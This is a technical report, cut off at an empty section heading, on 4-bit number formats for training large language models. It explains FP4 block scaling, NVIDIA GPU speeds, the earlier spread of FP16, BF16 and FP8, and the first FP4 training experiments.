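# 4-bit training of frontier AI models: how far the move to low precision has gone, how fast it could spread, and what it adds to available compute

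## Number formats, training arithmetic and what "4-bit training" can mean

4-bit training means training a neural network with arithmetic on numbers that are four bits long. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Most of the computation is multiplying large matrices. The chips that do it are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA, and they multiply faster when each number has fewer bits.

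Shorter number formats round more coarsely. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI chips, notes that formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and that developers have moved to shorter formats as new hardware came out for them. Training went from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8. NVIDIA's newest chips are fastest at 4 bits, where a number can take only fifteen different values. If the most capable models can be trained with numbers that coarse, chips that companies already own can do more training than their 8-bit speed suggests.

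### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, a few bits hold an exponent that sets the rough size, and the remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits. A format's short name gives the split: E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, plus the sign. For the short formats the standard rule, as Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, set it out, is

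value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M/2^m)

Here S, E and M are the whole numbers stored in the three fields, m is the number of mantissa bits, and the bias is a fixed offset that allows small exponents. When E is 0, the rule changes to (−1)^S × 2^(1 − bias) × M/2^m, which lets the format represent zero.

The usual 4-bit format (FP4) is E2M1 with an exponent bias of 1. It can represent only eight magnitudes, each with a plus or minus sign: 0 and 0.5 (exponent field E = 0), 1 and 1.5 (E = 1), 2 and 3 (E = 2), and 4 and 6 (E = 3). The gaps widen as the magnitudes grow. Nothing lies between 4 and 6, so a value of 5 must be rounded to one or the other, a 20% error either way.

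The exponent bits in a number format determine its range, and the mantissa bits determine its precision. BF16, the 16-bit format that was long the default for large models, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits, which give it the range of a 32-bit number and 128 steps per doubling. The 8-bit format E4M3 has eight steps per doubling and a maximum of 448, while E5M2, also 8-bit, has four steps per doubling and a maximum of 57,344. FP4 has two steps per doubling, and its largest value, 6, is only 12 times its smallest non-zero value. The numbers inside a network span a far wider range, so FP4 on its own would turn most of them into zeros or clip them at 6.

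### Block scaling

The remedy is to divide each small block of neighbouring values by a common factor before rounding, store the factor with the block, and multiply it back in later. The narrow range then has to cover only the values within one block.

Two 4-bit formats of this kind matter for training. MXFP4 is an open standard that Rouhani and colleagues at AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm published through the Open Compute Project, an industry group. In MXFP4, 32 values share one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, 16 values share a scale stored in E4M3, which can also represent values between powers of two, such as 0.8125.

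Suppose the largest value in a block is 5. The standard's basic rule for MXFP4 sets the scale by taking the largest power of two that does not exceed this value, which is 4, and dividing it by the largest power of two in FP4, also 4. The scale is therefore 1, and the 5 falls exactly halfway between the two nearest FP4 values, 4 and 6. The standard breaks ties by rounding to the value whose code ends in a zero bit, so 5 becomes 4, an error of 20%.

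NVFP4 scaling is meant to map the block's largest value, here 5, to 6, so the ideal scale is 5/6, or about 0.833. E4M3 values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0625 apart, so the scale is rounded to the nearest one, 0.8125. Dividing 5 by 0.8125 gives 6.15, which is clipped to 6. When the chip reads the block back, it gets 6 × 0.8125 = 4.875, an error of 2.5%.

NVFP4's finer scale can make the other values in the block more or less accurate. A 3.2 becomes 3 in MXFP4 and 3.25 in NVFP4, which is clearly closer, but a 1.1 becomes 1 in MXFP4 and about 1.22 in NVFP4, which is slightly worse. The finer scale reliably protects only the largest value. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), this means at least 6.25% of values, one in every sixteen, are stored at close to 8-bit precision. NVFP4's smaller blocks also help, because a single outlier forces a coarse scale on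 15 neighbours instead of 31.

Power-of-two scales also have to be rounded up or down, and either choice has a drawback. If the block's maximum is 7.9, the standard's basic rule still gives a scale of 1, and 7.9 clips to 6, a loss of 24%. NVIDIA's researchers round the scale up instead, because clipping had caused trouble in 8-bit training. But a block with a maximum just above 3 then gets a scale of 1, so its largest value rounds to 3 and the codes for 4 and 6 go unused, in a format that already has few codes.

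NVFP4 gives up range to get fractional scales. MXFP4 scales range from 2^−127 to 2^127, while E4M3 scales range only from 2^−9 to 448. NVIDIA therefore adds one 32-bit scale for the whole tensor (the full matrix or array), equal to 6 × 448 divided by the tensor's largest magnitude, so that every block scale fits into E4M3. The example above left this factor at 1. Computing it requires an extra pass through memory, because one pass must find the maximum before another can apply the scale.

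The shared scales also take up space. An NVFP4 block uses 64 bits for its 16 values and 8 bits for their scale, or 4.5 bits per value. MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per value, and MXFP8, the 8-bit format in the same open family, uses 8.25. NVFP4 therefore shrinks data by a factor of about 3.6 compared with BF16 and 1.8 compared with MXFP8, slightly less than the factors of 4 and 2 you would get from the nominal bit widths.

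The scales add little work to multiplication because they factor out. The dot product of two blocks is the product of their two scales times the sum of the products of their 4-bit elements. The chip can therefore multiply the elements in 4 bits and apply the scales once, to the sum.

### Peak speed by format

Shorter numbers speed up computation in two ways. Multiplier circuits shrink as mantissas get shorter, so more of them fit on a chip, and the same wires carry twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. NVIDIA (2022) said the 8-bit formats on its H100 chip halve the storage and double the throughput of 16-bit formats. The reduced storage matters because memory often can't supply data fast enough. An H100 can do almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second but reads only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so its multipliers sit idle part of the time unless it performs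 about 600 operations on each byte it reads. Halving the size of every number halves the bytes it has to read.

The table gives peak speeds in PFLOPS (thousand trillion operations a second) for one GPU. All figures are for dense computation, in which the chip performs every multiplication.

| GPU | BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit relative to 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | – |
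| B200 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 2× |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2× |
| B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 3× |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 3× |
| Rubin (training figures) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2× |

The B200 and GB200 belong to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, and the B300 and GB300 to Blackwell Ultra. Names with a G refer to GPUs in 72-GPU racks that also contain NVIDIA's own CPUs. They run slightly faster than the same GPUs on NVIDIA's eight-GPU boards. The rack figures follow from NVIDIA's specifications for the GB200, the GB300 and Rubin, its newest generation. For the older chips, NVIDIA (2023) lists the H200's sparse 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's specification page, lists the same speed for the H100. The dense speed of each chip is half that.

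Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed of NVIDIA chips up to Blackwell, but this rule of thumb works poorly for later chips. Blackwell Ultra is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The ratios depend on how NVIDIA divides the silicon among number formats. Between the B200 and B300 boards, 4-bit speed rose by half, 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point speeds did not change, and 8-bit integer speed fell from 72 thousand trillion operations a second to 3 thousand trillion. A developer that trains in 8 bits therefore gets more memory from a GB300 than from a GB200, but no faster matrix arithmetic. Counts of chips in H100-equivalents are usually based on peak 8-bit speeds, and on that measure the two are equal.

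Sales material often leads with a higher, sparse figure. NVIDIA's chips can skip half of the multiplications when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Ordinary training does not produce matrices with that pattern, so the dense figure is the relevant one. For most formats the dense figure is exactly half the sparse one, but this is not true of 4-bit speeds on the newest chips. According to NVIDIA's comparison of its chip generations, Blackwell Ultra does 20 PFLOPS sparse and 15 dense, whereas halving the sparse figure would give 10.

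Rubin's figures need even more care because the best-known one, 50 PFLOPS, is for inference, or running a finished model. NVIDIA and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* both label it a sparse specification. The sparsity can be used in attention, the part of a model that compares tokens with one another. According to NVIDIA's account of the architecture, the chip can compress the intermediate attention scores into the two-in-four pattern, so that later steps process only the non-zero ones. This does not speed up the matrix multiplications in a 4-bit training run, for which the figure is 35 PFLOPS.

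NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* presents the two Rubin numbers as speedups of 3.5 and 5 times over Blackwell. Both ratios use Blackwell's dense speed of 10. The 3.5 is a fair comparison, but the 5 compares Rubin's sparse speed with Blackwell's dense speed. Comparing sparse speeds for both would give 2.5.

### The three multiplications in a linear layer

Most of a language model's arithmetic happens in linear layers, which multiply a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Call the inputs X, with one row per token, and the weights W. Training needs three multiplications for each such layer:

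- The forward pass computes the layer's output, Y = XW.
- The activation gradient is G·Wᵀ, where G records how the prediction error would respond to small changes in Y. The result does the same for X, and the layer before needs it.
- The weight gradient is Xᵀ·G. It gives the direction in which to adjust W.

NVIDIA's engineers call the three matrix multiplications Fprop, Dgrad and Wgrad. Each takes the same number of operations, which is about 210 million per token in a layer with 5,120 inputs and 20,480 outputs. The total is about 630 million per token, with a third in the forward pass (Fprop) and two thirds in the gradients (Dgrad and Wgrad). This split strongly affects how much time 4-bit arithmetic can save.

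Even when all three matrix multiplications run in 4 bits, much of the training process does not. The GPU rounds the two input matrices to FP4, multiplies them, and adds up the products at higher precision, because a 4-bit running total would soon grow too large for small terms to change it. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the results are in BF16 or a 32-bit format.

The training software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight. Suppose a weight is 4, with a scale of 1, and each training step should raise it by 0.001. The next FP4 value is 6, so a weight stored only in FP4 would round back to 4 after every step. Even BF16 would lose the update, since its values near 4 are about 0.03 apart. In the master copy, the small steps add up. After a little more than a thousand steps, the weight passes 5, and the software rounds it to 6 in the 4-bit copy.

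The optimizer state also stays in 32 bits. It is the record of past gradients that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each step, and the popular Adam algorithm keeps two such numbers per weight. Together with the master copy, they take 12 bytes per weight whatever format the multiplications use, while the 4-bit working copy takes little more than half a byte. So 4-bit training cuts the data flowing into the multipliers much more than it cuts the total memory a run needs.

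NVIDIA's researchers also kept parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits: the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer, the normalization steps, the core of the attention mechanism and roughly 15% of the linear layers. A later NVIDIA recipe for MaxText, an open software library for training language models, is more conservative. It applies NVFP4 only to the feed-forward layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and keeps every multiplication inside the attention blocks at higher precision, on the grounds that attention amplifies rounding noise exponentially.

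### Quantization-aware, forward-only and full 4-bit training

Announcements use "4-bit training" for practices that have little in common as far as speed goes.

Quantization means rounding numbers to a shorter format, and quantization-aware training prepares a model to run in 4 bits after training. In the forward pass, the software rounds the weights, and sometimes the activations, to 4-bit values, then typically converts them back to BF16 and multiplies in BF16. When it computes gradients, it usually acts as if the rounding had not happened, because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere and gives no useful slope. The model gradually learns weights that still work well after rounding. When the multiplications are done in BF16, training gains no speed from a chip's 4-bit hardware. This form of training can therefore also run on an H100, which has no 4-bit multipliers, and the extra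 rounding makes each step a little slower.

Developers can convert a model to 4 bits after training it. NVIDIA did this with Nemotron 3 Ultra, its 550-billion-weight model, and the mostly NVFP4 version shrank the file from 1,121 to 352 gigabytes. On the older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200), the serving software stores those weights in 4 bits but multiplies in 16. A 4-bit download is therefore very weak evidence about how a developer trained the model.

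In 4-bit forward training, the chip itself multiplies in 4 bits, but only in the forward pass. The main example is Inkling 2 Small, which the American AI developer Thinking Machines Lab described in *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* in November 2026. The company ran the forward pass of the model's expert layers in NVFP4 and the gradient multiplications in MXFP8. (Expert layers are groups of parallel sub-networks, of which each token passes through only a few.) It treated the two passes differently because gradients average over many tokens. Random rounding errors mostly cancel in that average, while errors that consistently lean in one direction compound across layers and training steps. The company also wanted the model to run on the same 4-bit arithmetic in training and in use, which avoids having to convert it after training.

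Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from scores on them, has its own form of 4-bit training. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) presents software that runs expert layers in NVFP4 and lets the user compute the gradients at higher precision.

Full 4-bit training runs the forward multiplication and both gradient multiplications of most linear layers in 4 bits, as in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. The main difficulty is the gradients, which NVIDIA's recipe protects with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors average out, and with Hadamard transforms, which spread an outlier over its neighbours. The term "full" is loose, because some parts of training stay at higher precision, but all three multiplications run at the chip's 4-bit speed.

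The forward pass accounts for one third of the training arithmetic and the backward pass for two thirds, which limits the gain from moving only the forward pass to 4 bits. If a run spends all its time on linear layers in 8 bits, this change cuts the time to five sixths on a GB200 or a Rubin, where 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit. That is a speed-up of 1.2 times. On a GB300, where 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast, the time falls to seven ninths, a speed-up of about 1.29 times. Full 4-bit training could make the same run at most 2 times as fast on a GB200 or a Rubin and 3 times as fast on a GB300. Real runs gain less because they also spend time on other operations and on moving data between chips.

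A speedup is also worth less if it makes the model worse. Effective compute is the training a stock of chips supports, expressed as the amount of 8-bit training that would give the same model quality. If a 4-bit run processes tokens 1.5 times as fast as an 8-bit run but needs 5% more tokens to reach the same quality, the chips supply 1.5/1.05, or about 1.43, times the effective compute they would in 8 bits.

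## From 32 bits to 8: how fast earlier formats spread, 2017 to 2026

Deep learning took off on 32-bit numbers (FP32), which developers chose for their speed. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in 2012, ran on a graphics card that could do 1.6 trillion operations a second in 32 bits but only 0.2 trillion in 64, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026). Developers have since moved most training arithmetic to 16 bits, first in the FP16 format and then in BF16, and many have gone on to 8-bit floating point (FP8). Each move needed new chips. The moves to FP16 and FP8, which increased speed, also needed new methods because the shorter numbers at first made training fail.

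### FP16 and loss scaling

FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. NVIDIA dropped 16-bit floating point from its new GPUs around 2003 and brought it back in 2016. In 2017 its Volta generation, whose main chip was the V100, added tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small tiles of a matrix in a single operation. They raised peak speed eightfold, to 125 trillion operations a second. Lemieux and Overton consider FP16 essential to making tensor cores affordable.

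FP16's ten mantissa bits are precise enough for training, but its five exponent bits give too little range. It cannot represent values above 65,504 or non-zero values below 2^−24 (about 0.00000006), and many gradients are smaller than that. In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) found that many gradients in an object detector called Multibox SSD fell below FP16's minimum, while much of the upper part of the range went unused. When they trained the detector in FP16, it diverged, meaning its error grew instead of shrinking.

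Their remedy was loss scaling. The software multiplies the loss, the measure of prediction error, by a constant before it computes the gradients, which by the chain rule multiplies every gradient by the same constant. With a factor of 8, a gradient of 2^−27, which FP16 would round to zero, becomes 2^−24, the smallest positive value FP16 can represent. The software then divides the gradients by 8 before it updates the weights. With loss scaling, the detector scored 77.1%, against 76.9% in 32 bits.

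Narang and colleagues also kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which later recipes also used, and added up products in 32 bits. The master copy mattered a great deal for some networks. A Mandarin speech recognizer matched its 32-bit version with the copy, but had an 80% relative loss of accuracy without it. The researchers said their speech models, with up to 215 million weights, were the largest anyone had trained this way.

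Loss scaling was not enough for much larger language models. It can shift gradients within FP16's range, but it cannot widen the range, and it has no effect on the numbers in the forward pass. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that attention scores in its 130-billion-weight model exceeded FP16's maximum. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that above roughly 1.3 billion weights, loss scaling alone no longer kept training stable.

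According to *OPT* (2022), the loss diverged repeatedly while Meta was training its 175-billion-weight OPT model, and the team had to lower the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and restart from earlier checkpoints. It chose checkpoints where the loss-scaling factor, which the software adjusted automatically, was still at least 1. A factor below 1 is a bad sign because the software is then shrinking the gradients to keep them from overflowing.

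### BF16

BF16 solves the range problem by moving three of FP16's mantissa bits to the exponent. Google first used it to reduce the amount of data that machines exchanged during training, then built it into the second generation of its own AI chip, the TPU. NVIDIA added it with the A100 in 2020.

In *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues at Intel and Facebook tested whether BF16's seven mantissa bits were enough for training. They imitated the format by rounding off the lower half of each 32-bit number, and trained networks for images, speech, translation and recommendations. They used no loss scaling and changed no other training settings. AlexNet reached 57.2% accuracy in BF16, against 57.4% in 32 bits, and a German-to-English translation model scored the same in both formats.

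Training large language models later confirmed this at a larger scale than the 2019 experiments. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the 176-billion-weight BLOOM, first tried a 104-billion-weight model in FP16 on V100s, and training diverged irreversibly. It trained the final model on A100s, and *BLOOM* (2022) reports that BF16 solved the problem. The switch made training more stable and reduced tuning, but it saved no memory because both formats use 16 bits.

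Older chips slowed the spread of BF16. V100s do not support it, so BigScience trained its smaller BLOOM models, which ran on V100s, in FP16, as one of its members explained in the forum thread *bfloat 16 vs float 16*. *GLM-130B* also cites the lack of V100 support as a drawback of BF16, because it would have limited who could use the finished model. The stock of chips turned over slowly. In Pilz, Sanders and colleagues' data on large AI computing systems (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025), V100s made up more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, and the A100 became the most common chip only by 2023, three years after its launch.

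Developers did not always use a new format when their chips supported it. Meta trained OPT on 992 A100s, which could compute in BF16, but kept the model's weights in FP16.

### Epoch AI's count of adoption times

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) measured how long new number formats took to spread across the field. FP16 and BF16 each gained early users within two years, reached half of models around year three and became the default within five. FP8 training was just emerging when the study came out in May 2025, and Epoch projected that it could become standard by about 2028 if it followed the same path. Four-bit training might come next, though Epoch described stability at such low precision as an open problem.

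The researchers started from 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A script collected each model's technical report and public code, searched them for terms such as "fp16" and "mixed_precision", and copied the 3,000 characters on either side of every match. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, first extracted findings and their supporting evidence from these passages. In a second stage, it assigned each model one label based on the findings, giving reports priority over code that might have changed since.

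This identified the format of 272 of the 837 models, or 32%. The researchers did the same with a larger database of more than 1,500 models, which also includes less notable ones. They identified the format of 570 and saw very similar trends.

The script got the format wrong in 8 of the 194 rows checked by hand, an error rate of about 4%. Most of the mistakes were for models whose format it had to infer from context, such as the chips available at the time or a software library's defaults. The labels are accurate enough for a trend measured in years, but the check did not cover the 565 models for which the script found no format.

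Those 565 include many high-profile recent models, because their developers publish few technical details. Epoch AI also observed that early adopters of a new format tend to be close to the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. The models most likely to switch early are therefore also most likely to be missing from the data, so the measured curve probably lags behind what the leading labs do.

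Counting models has a similar effect, because a small university model counts as much as one trained with a thousand times the compute. If the largest runs switch first, a new format will account for half of all training compute before it accounts for half of all models. The share of compute is more useful for estimating how much work the world's chips can do, and it probably shifts in less than the study's three years.

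The study also rests on only two completed cycles, and developers had different reasons to switch in each. FP16 was faster than FP32 but harder to use. BF16 was easier to use than FP16, so developers had little reason to refuse it once chips supported it. FP8 is more like FP16 because it offers more speed but is harder to use, and this is even more true of 4-bit formats.

### FP8 from the H100 to DeepSeek-V3

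Researchers had some success with 8-bit training as early as 2019. In 2022 NVIDIA, Arm and Intel published the FP8 format that PyTorch, the most widely used deep-learning library, now supports. Developers usually used the format's E4M3 variant for weights and activations and its E5M2 variant for gradients, which need more range.

Even so, FP8 needs scale factors. The early method gave each tensor a single factor that scaled its largest value to the format's maximum, so one outlier could set the scale for millions of other values. When an outlier is scaled to 448, the maximum in E4M3, any value smaller than about 1/29,000 of it loses precision.

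The first systems with H100s, NVIDIA's first chip with FP8 arithmetic, shipped in late 2022, and only about a year later a model near the frontier had been trained in FP8. The American start-up Inflection AI had more than 3,500 H100s in one cluster by 27 June 2023, according to its *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023). It presented its flagship language model on 22 November, SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI debuts new flagship Inflection-2 LLM trained on 5,000 H100 chips* (2023) reported. In its own announcement, *Inflection-2*, the company said it had trained the model in FP8 mixed precision with about 10^25 operations, which made it one of the largest training runs of its day.

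Few developers followed at first. *To FP8 and Back Again* (May 2024) concluded that the available FP8 methods were not robust enough to replace 16-bit training economically. It argued that a faster format saves money only if it is about as stable as the old one and no more sensitive to the training settings. IBM researchers, writing for PyTorch, had trained a 3-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens in FP8 with quality comparable to BF16, but had not yet carried out a planned larger run. As late as September 2025, *InfiR2* (Wang, Cai and colleagues) attributed slow adoption to the lack of a complete open recipe.

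DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, came closest to supplying one in December 2024. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights that the company trained on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. All three multiplications in most linear layers ran in FP8. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the model was the first open large model to use FP8 in training.

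DeepSeek handled outliers with block scaling, giving each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale factor. It did this in software, with larger blocks than those in the formats NVIDIA later built into Blackwell. Because the scale factors kept values in range, DeepSeek could also use the more precise E4M3 format for gradients, where earlier recipes had used E5M2.

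The other problem was that the H800 chip keeps only about 14 bits of the running total when it adds up FP8 products. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. The company's software therefore moved the partial sum out of the tensor cores after every 128 products and added it to a 32-bit total elsewhere on the chip. It applied the scale factors in the same step.

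DeepSeek kept the embeddings, attention and other sensitive parts at higher precision, as NVIDIA's later 4-bit recipe does. It did the same for the small networks that choose which experts each token goes to. The master weights and gradients stayed in 32 bits, but DeepSeek cut Adam's two running averages from 32 bits to BF16, with no visible harm. It also created a 12-bit format, with five exponent and six mantissa bits, for one set of stored activations that the attention gradients depend on.

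To test the whole scheme, DeepSeek trained two models, with 16 and 230 billion weights, on about a trillion tokens in both FP8 and BF16. The loss differed between the two formats by less than 0.25%, which the company considers within the normal variation between runs. This is good evidence, but the larger test model was about a third the size of V3.

DeepSeek-V3 appeared about 26 months after the first H100 systems shipped and 13 months after Inflection-2. H100s had passed half of the installed performance in the data of Pilz and colleagues only five months earlier, so a developer who waited for a published large-scale method waited roughly as long as the chip took to become the most common one.

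### When 8-bit training began

The interval from chip to adoption depends heavily on which model marks the start of adoption. FP8 took about a year if the milestone is Inflection-2, and more than two if it is DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's projection implies a start four to five years before 2028, in 2023 or 2024, which fits the first large FP8 runs better than the format's publication in 2022.

Pilz and colleagues ran into the difficulty when they measured the growth of AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Rating every machine at its fastest format would have overstated the practical performance of those from the early 2020s, which supported 8-bit arithmetic that developers did not yet widely use for training. Correcting for this required knowing when 8-bit training became widespread, and the researchers were unsure because developers usually do not report the precision they train in. They used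 16-bit speed for their trends and acknowledged that this leaves out the real gains from shorter formats.

Labs therefore first used a format sometime between the launch of the first chips that supported it and the first public report of its use. A lab may have trained in FP8 for a year or more before anyone outside it knew.

### FP8 in 2026

Among developers that publish their methods, FP8 is now a normal choice for training very large models. According to Lemieux and Overton, Meta used FP8 only to run Llama 3 but trained Llama 4 with it in 2025. *Delta-Matching* (Tang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of Ling-1T, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. Its developers found that the loss with FP8 differed from the loss with BF16 by at most 0.25% after 900 billion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that DeepSeek built the training software for its next generation of models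 on V3's.

Smaller developers also use FP8. DeepL, a German translation company, pretrains its language models in FP8 on a system of 544 H100s. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model whose training went back to the simple method of one scale per tensor, though the gain in training speed was only about ten percent. In March 2026, *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) described low precision as a standard technique for training large language models efficiently.

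Epoch AI's figures stop in May 2025, so the share of new models these cases represent is unknown. The published cases tend to be large models, where the study suggests adoption would come early. They are consistent with the format becoming standard by 2028, and perhaps somewhat sooner for the largest training runs.

No frontier lab is publicly known to still use BF16 as its main format for pretraining, the long first phase of training on text. This is only weak evidence that they have all stopped using it, because most don't disclose their formats. Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest disclosed case of a frontier lab training in FP8.

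FP8 runs also still use BF16. Even the systems that use 8 bits most widely keep the core of attention at higher precision, and Tang and colleagues worked out one reason why. Attention turns each token's comparison scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the gradients of those scores should add up to zero. Fast attention software enforces this with a correction computed from the output saved in the forward pass. In FP8, the forward and backward passes round their numbers separately, so the correction no longer makes the gradients add up to zero, and a small error enters them at every step.

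A model with 1.67 billion weights, trained on 30 billion tokens, ended with a loss of 1.897 when its attention ran in FP8 with the usual correction, far above the 1.418 it reached with 16-bit attention. The FP8 loss fell to 1.416 when the researchers computed the correction from the unrounded probabilities and the same rounded numbers that the backward pass used.

Training in 8 bits can still be unstable with block scaling. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) reports that some MXFP8 runs diverged and never recovered, mainly with larger models and longer runs, while BF16 runs stayed stable. But NVIDIA matched BF16 with simulated MXFP8 when training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, so the outcome depends on the training recipe.

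Such failures may not show up in small tests, just as FP16's problems hardly showed in networks of 215 million weights. Tang and colleagues found that uncorrected FP8 attention caused only a modest loss gap at 569 million weights, and that the damage began earlier at 5.3 billion than at 1.67 billion. When they extended a model to longer texts at a low learning rate, the loss gap took about 19,000 training steps to exceed 0.01.

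## The first 4-bit experiments and the question of the best number of bits, late 2024 to mid-2025

Using fewer bits per number makes a chip faster, but the coarser rounding makes each operation less useful for training, and at some point the lost quality must outweigh the extra speed. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) estimated that 7 to 8 bits give the best model for a given amount of compute, which would make 4-bit training wasteful. By May 2025 four groups had trained language models partly or wholly in 4 bits, and one of them argued that 4 bits could be the best choice.

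### Fewer bits as fewer weights

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. The usual form is L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, and researchers fit the constants to many small training runs. Kumar and colleagues replaced N with a smaller, effective number of weights:

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D^β + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

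P_w is the number of bits for the weights, P_a for the activations (the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer) and P_kv for the keys and values that attention stores about earlier tokens. Each γ measures how sensitive the corresponding part of the model is to rounding. At 16 bits every bracket is close to 1, but at 4 bits their product is far below 1. A model trained in few bits therefore predicts text about as well as a smaller model trained in many bits.

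The researchers fitted the constants to 465 training runs, with models of 30 to 220 million weights and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They varied the precision from 3 to 12 bits and added BF16 runs for comparison. They simulated rounding to integer formats in software on H100s and applied it only in the forward pass.

The best precision then follows from a cost model. Kumar and colleagues assumed that a run costs an amount proportional to N × D × P, so halving the bits P pays for twice as many weights or tokens. If f(P) is the share of the weights that remain effective, a fixed budget buys an amount of effective training (effective weights times tokens) proportional to f(P)/P. The best precision is the one with the highest ratio, and it is the same for every budget. The constants in the paper's appendix give these values:

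| Bits | Effective share of the weights, f(P) | Effective training for the same cost (8 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Suppose a developer can afford to train a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens in 8 bits. By this formula, it will predict as well as a model with 830 million unrounded weights. In 4 bits, the same money pays for 2 billion weights, but only 19% of them, or about 380 million, are effective, so the model predicts less well. Matching the 8-bit model in 4 bits would take about 4.3 billion weights and cost 2.2 times as much.

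Kumar and colleagues presented the trend as their finding and warned that the constants would differ in other set-ups. When they trained models of 220 million to 1.6 billion weights with floating-point rounding, the best precision was again near 7 to 8 bits.

### Four experiments with FP4

The first FP4 experiments differed in which parts of training they ran in 4 bits. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization*, rounded weights and activations to FP4 for the forward pass and kept the gradients at higher precision. Tseng, Yu and Park (2025), in *Training LLMs with MXFP4*, instead ran both gradient multiplications in MXFP4 and the forward pass in BF16 or FP8. Two groups then ran the forward multiplication and both gradient multiplications in 4 bits. Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *FP4 All the Way*, used NVFP4, while Castro,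 Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, used MXFP4.

| Study | Multiplications in 4 bits | Largest runs | Loss gap to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Forward | 13 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | 4.8% |
| Tseng and colleagues | Both gradients | 6.7 billion weights, 21 billion tokens; 1.3 billion weights, 210 billion tokens | None to two decimals (validation loss) |
| Chmiel and colleagues | All three | 7 billion weights, about 200 billion tokens | Slight, then closed by a final phase with BF16 gradients |
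| Castro and colleagues | All three | 7 billion weights, short run | 2.9% |

All of these training runs simulated 4-bit arithmetic, as in quantization-aware training, on chips without FP4 multipliers, such as H100s and Intel's Gaudi2. The simulation reproduces the rounding errors, so the runs provide useful evidence about loss but not about speed.

### Outliers in the forward pass

Wang and colleagues found activations much harder to round to 4 bits than weights. In tests on a 1.3-billion-weight model, rounding only the weights raised the loss slightly, while rounding only the activations made training break down. Outliers caused the breakdown because the researchers gave all of a token's activations a single scale, which an outlier made too coarse for the other values.

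To fix this, they capped the most extreme values and multiplied the capped matrix in FP4. The part they cut off formed a matrix with only about 2% nonzero entries, which they multiplied separately at higher precision.

Even so, the loss was 2.4% higher than in BF16 at 1.3 billion weights, and 4.8% higher at 7 and 13 billion. The paper calls the degradation minimal. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the 13-billion-weight model scored slightly better in FP4 than in BF16 (54.95 against 54.44), but those benchmarks are probably too noisy to show a gap of this size.

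The losses are easier to interpret because every model was trained on the same amount of text. If we interpolate between the BF16 results, the 13-billion-weight FP4 model predicts text about as well as a BF16 model with just under 10 billion weights, and the 7-billion-weight FP4 model does about as well as one with about 4.7 billion. Using a 4-bit forward pass was therefore like training a model with roughly a quarter to a third fewer weights. This reduction is substantial, but much smaller than the 81% in Kumar and colleagues' formula.

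### Random rounding for the gradients

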